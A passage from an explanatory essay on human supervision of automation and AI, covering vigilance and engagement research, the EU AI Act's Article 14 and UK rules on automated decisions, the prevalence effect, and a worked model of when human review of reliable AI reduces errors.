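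The calculation implies that if a check is worth making at all, it is worth making every ten seconds, because each check has the same chance of finding a failure until the whole period is covered. Making the automation more reliable should not change how often people check until failures become too rare to make checking worthwhile. In a real job the answer would be less extreme, because frequent checks increasingly interfere with other work.

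*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* reached a similar conclusion about reliability with a more detailed model. It assigned costs to the ways people can divide their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and the best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. When applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it at a higher cost than necessary. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would be expected to make it less efficient. This is a good reason to doubt that complacency explains all of their poor performance, although the result depends on the costs the modellers chose.

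In the 1993 experiment, the people with variable automation provide a simpler standard of comparison. They caught far more failures than those with constant automation and did no worse at their other tasks, so the constant-automation group could evidently have checked more with little harm to their other work. Moray and Inagaki's point about blame still holds, because the display gave people no sign that they were missing anything.

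### Looking without noticing

People can miss a failure even while looking straight at it. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* (Dehais, Lafont and colleagues, 2020) proposes describing the states in which this happens along two axes, arousal and engagement, instead of the single axis of workload.

In one account, low engagement can take the form of mind wandering, which is associated with low arousal, or effort withdrawal, which is associated with high arousal. Effort withdrawal means giving up, for instance because success seems very unlikely. Highly engaged people can become so absorbed that they persist with a plan that no longer makes sense, such as landing at all costs in bad weather, or fail to see or hear something unexpected.

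Dehais and colleagues developed the model because they thought limited mental resources could not explain these lapses. A crew determined to land is usually capable of turning away, and often tries harder as the landing becomes less feasible. Passive monitoring uses few resources, yet people's minds wander during it. And if people overlooked unexpected events because they lacked capacity, those with more working memory should overlook fewer, but several studies have found no such relation. This last argument is weaker than it looks because an event is usually unexpected only once, so each person supplies a single hit or miss, which makes a modest correlation hard to detect.

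The model helps explain why a daydreaming operator and one absorbed in another fault may both look at a gauge without taking in the reading. The Eastern Air Lines crew were absorbed in another fault when the altitude chime sounded. Competing tasks can therefore reduce noticing as well as checking. Disengagement can also reduce checking, since a bored person may look out of the window. The invented numbers separate the effects of disengagement and competing tasks too neatly, and only measurements can show how much each affects noticing and checking.

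More interesting work might help someone who has disengaged, but someone absorbed in the wrong thing needs an interruption. Dehais and colleagues cite experiments in which the information people were fixated on disappeared for about a fifth of a second, which helped them abandon a failing plan. In another experiment, yellow chevrons pulsing once a second drew people's attention to something they had overlooked. Such interruptions have to come at the right moment, which is difficult if the automation has not detected its own failure.

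Dehais and colleagues acknowledge that their model is still conceptual. It does not specify how low or high engagement must be before people miss things. Placing mind wandering at low arousal is also doubtful, because a restless operator can daydream too. The model still keeps part of the inverted U, since it relies on evidence that the front of the brain works best at moderate levels of dopamine and noradrenaline (norepinephrine). The researchers suggest that long, unrewarding supervision lowers both. Because the model has two axes, it can fit even more results than the inverted U, so it needs independent measures of arousal and engagement.

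### What decides which problem is worse

The length of the watch partly determines whether busyness or idleness causes more missed failures. Another task can take someone's eyes off a display from the first minute, while disengagement often takes longer to develop, at least in people who are new to the job. Short experiments are therefore likely to make competing tasks look like the bigger problem. Disengagement may matter more on a long night shift with little other work.

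When failures are rare, people have less reason to look for them and need stronger evidence before reporting one, so they are less likely to do either. Planted test failures might help someone who sees an odd reading and dismisses it, but more checking would not.

How noticeable a failure is also affects why people miss it. If it is obvious to anyone who looks, nearly all misses will come from not looking. If it is faint, people may miss it even when they check often, and their state of mind matters more. How long the failure lasts matters separately, since a slow fault in a chemical process gives an operator many chances to look, whereas a car drifting out of its lane may give the driver only one.

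Extra work can interfere with monitoring, as the questions about the road seemed to, or help it, as clicking on each new aircraft did. The evidence is mixed on whether the extra task should use a different sense from the monitoring task. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study in which loading working memory worsened the vigilance decrement only when the load used the same sense as the monitoring task, and another that found no effect even then.

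Young describes the "redlines" of underload and overload as elusive, and these influences may be why. Two jobs can have the same workload rating even though people look at the right place nearly all the time in one and hardly ever in the other.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Comparing different amounts of work is difficult because adding a task usually changes what people see. In *Cognitive load mitigates the executive but not the arousal vigilance decrement*, Luna, Barttfeld and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by showing everyone the same things and changing only the instructions. Their 96 students saw a row of arrows or a countdown about every four seconds. Some only had to respond when the middle arrow was out of line, some only had to stop the countdown, and some had to do both. The researchers also used data from an earlier study in which people had a third task,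 reporting which way the middle arrow pointed.

People got worse at detecting the misplaced arrows unless they had two tasks, as an inverted U predicts. Mental fatigue rose most among people whose only task was detecting the arrows, which is hard to explain if more work always tires people faster.

A larger study did not reproduce the result. Hemmerich, Lupiáñez and Martín-Arévalo (2024), in *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands*, gave 120 new participants either one job or two and compared them with 120 earlier participants who had done all three. The researchers had predicted that vigilance would not decline in people with two jobs, but it declined in all three groups, most of all in those with three jobs. Half of the participants also received a weak electrical current through the scalp, but it made no difference to the decline with one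 or two jobs.

Misplaced arrows appeared about every 20 seconds in both studies, far more often than a reliable machine fails, but the method would still suit an experiment on supervising automation. Everyone could watch the same automated gauges beside the same additional material. One group would only watch the gauges, and two others would each have an extra task that people rated as equally demanding. One task would require looking at the far side of the screen, and the other would require reading values from the gauges. If performance depends only on load, the two busy groups should catch the same number of failures, but the two-step account predicts that the group reading the gauges will catch more. An eye tracker would show whether people looked at the faulty gauge in time, and researchers could then count how often those who did reported the failure.

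The experimenter should also vary the failures themselves. In the invented numbers, making a failure more conspicuous could raise the bored monitor's chance of noticing it when they look from 0.45 to 0.95, and their detection from 43% to 90%. It would hardly help the busy monitor, who already notices nearly everything they look at. Leaving the failure visible for 20 seconds instead of 10 would mainly help the busy monitor, who looks every 17 seconds and so would always look in time and catch 95%. The bored monitor would improve only from 43% to 45%. A defender of the single curve could argue that easier failures move its peak, but would have to predict the direction and size of the shift before seeing the results.

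Changes in performance over time would give further evidence. Rann and Almor point out that overload and underload can both make performance fall during a session, which makes them hard to tell apart. If people are redirecting their effort to whichever task seems more worthwhile, they should get better at one task and worse at the other. To check for this, the experimenter should score the extra task as well as the gauges.

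The experiment would need many people, because each should face only one failure. An experimenter needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share who catch the failure. Testing three kinds of work with three kinds of failure (ordinary, more conspicuous and longer-lasting) requires nine groups, or more than 700 people, and each person would have to watch long enough to become bored.

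## Underload as an objection to compulsory human review of reliable AI

When AI helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a visa, the law increasingly calls for a person who can check its decisions and overrule them. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says this is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy. But if people monitor a machine less well when it rarely fails, compulsory review may achieve the least when the AI is very reliable.

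### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, asylum and criminal justice, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, overrule its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

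Article 14 does not apply yet. Many of the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the article's new start dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

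Even then, Article 14 will require oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but generally not a human check of every decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work.

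Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the article for requiring awareness of the bias instead of regulating the bias itself. The article also places that duty on the supplier, although the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system. Laux and Ruschemeier want technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

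The United Kingdom approaches the problem through data protection law, which counts a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The law used to ban such decisions, with narrow exceptions, when they had legal or similarly serious effects. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the law has mostly permitted them, with safeguards, since 5 February 2026. The safeguards include the right to ask for a person to intervene and to contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive information such as health data.

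British organisations can therefore often choose between having a person review each decision before it takes effect and automating the decision but offering review afterwards. Under draft guidance from the data protection regulator, the ICO (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026), the first option requires a reviewer who has the training and authority to change the outcome and who considers the relevant facts in every case. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply "meaningful involvement" inconsistently.

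The two laws can create different jobs. Someone overseeing a system under Article 14 may watch a stream of output and step in occasionally, like a control-room operator. A British reviewer who has to consider every case is more like an inspector on a production line. Underload is a more obvious danger in the first job than in the second.

### From a reliable machine to a poor reviewer

The objection to compulsory review is that reviewers catch a smaller share of a system's errors as it becomes more reliable. A reviewer who checks case after case without finding anything wrong comes to expect the next decision to be right and looks less carefully. The reviewer may also be unable to follow the system's reasoning and, as Bainbridge argued, can then judge only whether the result looks acceptable. A legal duty to review would therefore reassure the public without giving it much protection.

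In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) argue that AI in radiology, intensive care and industrial control turns people who used to look for problems into passive overseers. They say these overseers are likely to disengage further as the AI becomes more reliable, and may then be least prepared when it makes a mistake. Their review supports this prediction with research on vigilance in general, but does not test it on people reviewing AI.

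A forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, raises the same objection to Article 14, arguing that more capable systems will be harder to supervise. It goes too far in claiming that Article 14 does not acknowledge the problem, since the text mentions automation bias. But people who are aware of a bias may still be unable to resist it, and even experts become complacent about automation.

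Ben Green makes a different objection that people often cite alongside the one about underload. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. As a result, he argues, the policies legitimise faulty algorithms and help agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility. He is concerned with systems that make too many errors, so his argument would stand even if reliability had no effect on reviewers.

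Anyone who accepts the reliability objection can respond in a few ways. One is to wait until a system is much more reliable than a human expert and then let it work without a reviewer. Another is to have the person make some of the decisions instead of checking the machine's. A third is to use tools that are plainly fallible, on the grounds that nobody will trust them blindly. The 1993 complacency experiment counts against this third idea, because people were no better at monitoring automation that was much less reliable.

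Even if underload makes reviewers miss a larger share of errors, a more reliable AI can still lead to better decisions. Suppose that one system errs in 10% of cases and its alert reviewer corrects 80% of the errors, while another errs in 0.2% of cases and its inattentive reviewer corrects 30%. If the reviewers introduce no mistakes of their own, errors remain in 2% of cases with the first system and 0.14% with the second. The objection is therefore about whether review is worth requiring, and part of it holds even without underload, because a reviewer whose attention never fades will also prevent fewer errors when there are fewer to find.

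### Missing what is rarely there

The closest laboratory match to reviewing decisions one by one is visual search, in which people examine a series of images and report whether each contains a target. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* with cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools they were looking for when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

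Some of these misses may happen because someone who has answered "no" dozens of times in a row presses the same key again before realising that a target is there. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and the prevalence effect largely disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that in harder searches people still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct themselves. An undo button might therefore help a reviewer who approves a decision too hastily, but not one who has overlooked the error.

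The effect also occurs among experts at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe describe adding 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. They knew the later session was unusual, which may have made them more careful, but the result makes it hard to attribute the effect to boredom among student participants.

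People can also miss a particular kind of target because it is rare. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analysed millions of searches in a phone game about airport security. Players found only about 27% of the illegal items that appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags, although other illegal items were much more common. A reviewer may similarly become good at catching an AI system's usual mistakes and still miss an unusual one.

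The prevalence effect does not require underload. People in these experiments had a new image to search every few seconds, and hospital radiologists are rarely short of work. Later research by Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss rare targets mainly because they become less willing to report them. The effect therefore supports the claim that people will review reliable AI poorly, but not the explanation that they have too little to do.

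The comparison with AI review is also imperfect. A searcher looks for an object in the picture, whereas the evidence that a loan decision is wrong may not be in the file. The reviewer usually sees the AI's answer first, which may influence their own. But a reviewer may have several minutes for each case and can ask for more information. The experiments are good evidence that the share of errors caught will fall as errors become rarer, but they can't show how large that share will be in a benefits office.

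### When does review reduce errors?

Reviewers can also introduce errors by overturning decisions that were correct. Suppose that the AI errs with probability *p*, that the reviewer catches and corrects a share *h* of its errors, and that the reviewer wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct decisions. Review prevents *h* × *p* errors per case and creates *f* × (1 − *p*), so it reduces the total only if:

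*h* × *p* > *f* × (1 − *p*)

If the AI errs in 0.2% of cases and the reviewer catches half of the errors, review reduces the total number of errors only when *f* is below 0.5 × 0.002 ÷ 0.998, or about 0.1%. That means overturning fewer than about one correct decision in a thousand. The table shows the results for 100,000 decisions, of which the AI gets 200 wrong.

| Correct decisions overturned | AI errors left after review | Errors the reviewer adds | Total errors |
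|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 1% | 100 | 998 | 1,098 |

A reviewer who overturns 1% of the AI's correct decisions would leave more than five times as many errors as the AI working alone, even though such a reviewer sounds careful.

The calculation changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Suppose the AI decides whether to stop a disabled person's benefit, and wrongly stopping it does 50 times as much harm as wrongly continuing it. If the reviewer sees only decisions to stop the benefit, and 0.2% of these are wrong, catching one AI error prevents as much harm as 50 wrong reversals would cause. The limit on *f* rises from 0.1% to 5%, which is much easier to meet. If the reviewer sees only decisions to continue the benefit, a wrong reversal does 50 times as much harm as a missed AI error, and the limit drops to about 0.002%. Whether a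 review duty makes sense can therefore depend on which decisions it covers, even when the same system makes them all.

Review also takes time. At three minutes a case, 100,000 reviews take 5,000 hours. If the reviewer catches 100 errors, that is 50 hours of work per error, and those hours might do more good spent improving the system or helping people appeal.

*h* and *f* are connected, because a reviewer who becomes less willing to overturn the AI will catch fewer of its errors but also overturn fewer correct decisions. Signal detection theory can show how willing a reviewer should be. For a reviewer with a fairly good sensitivity (d′) of 2.1, the best response criterion (β) is 499 if both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the AI errs in 0.2% of cases. At that criterion, the reviewer catches only about 6 of the 200 errors and adds about 3 new ones.

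This reviewer is doing the best possible job with the information available and would do more harm by objecting more often, but someone watching would see almost nothing except approvals and might suspect boredom or complacency. If missing an AI error is 50 times as bad as a wrong reversal, the best β falls to about 10. The same reviewer should then catch about 96 of the errors and wrongly overturn about 1,600 correct decisions. A low catch rate is not enough to show that a reviewer is underloaded, or even doing badly.

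A reviewer can catch many more errors without overturning many more correct decisions only by getting better at telling the two apart. Extra activity might help a reviewer who has stopped paying attention, but one who is already attentive needs better evidence, such as documents the AI did not have.

Adding a second reviewer does not solve the problem. Under the EU's rule for biometric matches, both people must confirm a match, so either can block it. If each independently catches half of the false matches, together they catch 75%, but they also block nearly twice as many true matches as one reviewer would. If 0.2% of matches are false and each reviewer wrongly rejects 0.1% of the true ones, there would be slightly more errors with two reviewers than with none. A better justification for the rule is that a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. Sharpe and colleagues warn, however, that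 when several people oversee the same system, each may assume that someone else will catch the failure, in which case two reviewers would catch fewer than 75% of false matches.

### How people review AI now

Coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands for a user, provide some of the largest records of human review. Many ask for permission before they act. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these requests. It was concerned about approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

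The 93% figure does not show whether they had stopped. Suppose 5% of requests should be refused. A careful user who refuses 90% of the bad requests and 2.6% of the good ones approves 93% overall. So does a user who refuses 7% of requests at random without reading them. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests were bad.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which would be surprising if they had simply stopped watching. They may have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble, which could be sensible if most steps are harmless. But experienced users may also set harder tasks, and people who disliked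 the agent had probably stopped using it, so the comparison doesn't show how any one person changed.

These approval requests usually interrupt developers in the middle of their own work, so the problem is closer to having too many prompts than to having nothing to do. Some of the developers' trust may also be justified, since they can often undo a bad edit.

Experiments with planted errors are better at showing unjustified trust. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the advice in three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received only sound advice. All 44 had trained to use AI and were free to ignore the advice.

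The result is good evidence that bad advice can mislead trained reviewers, but weak evidence for the reliability objection. Errors appeared in half of the six cases, so they were not rare, and six cases are too few to simulate long, uneventful monitoring. The doctors were also not underloaded, since they were diagnosing patients, yet they still relied too much on the AI.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured a particular race. When the bias was severe, people followed the AI's preference up to about 90% of the time. Here too, the AI was often wrong, so people did not need to see a long record of good decisions before deferring to it.

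Security teams appear to be overloaded rather than underloaded. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites an industry report in which these teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and regard 83% as false alarms. They have learned to ignore a system that is usually wrong, which is nearly the opposite of becoming complacent about one that is usually right. The paper also cites a long-term study at a working security centre, where analysts used a language model mostly to make sense of events rather than to reach final judgements. Some people who work with AI therefore make the decisions themselves instead of reviewing the AI's.

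The recent evidence thus points to overload, unjustified trust and some trust that may be justified, but very little of it points specifically to underload. That may be partly because researchers have not studied the right conditions. To test the reliability objection, they would have to follow people who review a system that errs perhaps once in 500 cases, for long enough that the reviewers become used to it. They would also need to know which of the system's decisions were wrong, and to compare quiet workplaces with busy ones.

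### What review is for, and which cases need it

Review can serve purposes other than reducing errors. A person who loses a benefit may want to explain circumstances that the system did not consider, and may reasonably feel that an official should listen. The person may also want someone to be answerable for the decision. These reasons can justify human involvement even where it leaves the number of errors unchanged. They do not justify a reviewer who approves everything in seconds, because such a reviewer neither listens nor takes real responsibility. Green argues that oversight policies can help agencies avoid responsibility, and in this case an agency can blame the official who signed off a decision that nobody could realistically have checked.

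Review on request also does better in the break-even calculation, because people who have suffered an error are more likely to complain. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 people appeal, including 100 of the 200 whose decisions were wrong. Errors now make up 10% of the cases under review. A reviewer who catches half of them can wrongly overturn up to 5.6% of the correct decisions before doing more harm than good, compared with 0.1% when every decision is reviewed. Appeals also tend to bring new information, which makes errors easier to recognise. But review on request misses people who do not know that they can appeal or cannot face doing so, and nobody appeals against a mistake in their own favour.

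Another way to make errors less rare for the reviewer is to send them only doubtful cases. If the 2% of cases the AI is least certain about contain half of the errors, the reviewer sees 2,000 cases with 100 errors, a rate of 5%, and can wrongly overturn up to about 2.6% of the correct decisions. But nobody will see the other 100 errors, which the AI made confidently.

A Swedish breast screening trial of more than 105,000 women suggests that routing can work (Hernström et al., 2025, *Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence Trial*). For half of the women, AI scored each mammogram for risk, then two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest. Compared with the usual two readings for everyone, this reduced the reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers, with a similar rate of false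 alarms. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, so the improvement can't all be attributed to routing. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial does not show that it would be safe to leave the low-risk ones unread.

Conklin and colleagues propose also adjusting review to the reviewer's workload. In their design for submarine crews, software estimates how busy the operator is from signs such as the number of nearby vessels, and sends fewer low-value alerts when the operator is overloaded. In quiet periods it sends more cases for direct review, which would also give an underloaded operator something useful to do. Because hiding cases could make the operator complacent about the rest, they would keep every hidden case for later audit and regularly send some for compulsory review. They have not yet tested whether the design improves detection.

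Reviewing a random sample of decisions can reveal a rise in an AI's error rate, but it doesn't protect the people whose cases are not sampled. If the AI errs in 0.2% of cases, a sample of 1,000 out of 100,000 would contain about two errors, and a reviewer who catches half would find one. If a change to the system raised the error rate to 5%, the same reviewer would find about 25 errors, and managers would know that something was wrong. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the unchecked decisions would still count as automated. A British organisation could still use sampling to monitor decisions that it openly treats as automated, provided that it meets the other safeguards.

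For many reviewers, though, the immediate problem is a lack of time. The Ford School (2025) quotes Green as telling the *Financial Times* that human overseers have many cases to get through on a tight schedule. An extra activity to keep them alert would leave them even less time. They need fewer cases or more time for each, which is another reason to send them only the cases where they can make a difference.

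Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to show that their form of human oversight works and submit the evidence for public approval. An agency would then have to estimate *h* and *f* in the break-even calculation for its own reviewers, which it could do by planting known errors among real cases, as airport security does with images of weapons. The planted errors would have to be nearly as rare as real ones, or the reviewers would become more willing to object and the test would overstate how many real errors they catch. Evans and colleagues needed nine months to add 100 cases to one hospital's work without noticeably changing how often radiologists saw cancer, so an agency with a very reliable system would need either a long trial or many reviewers.
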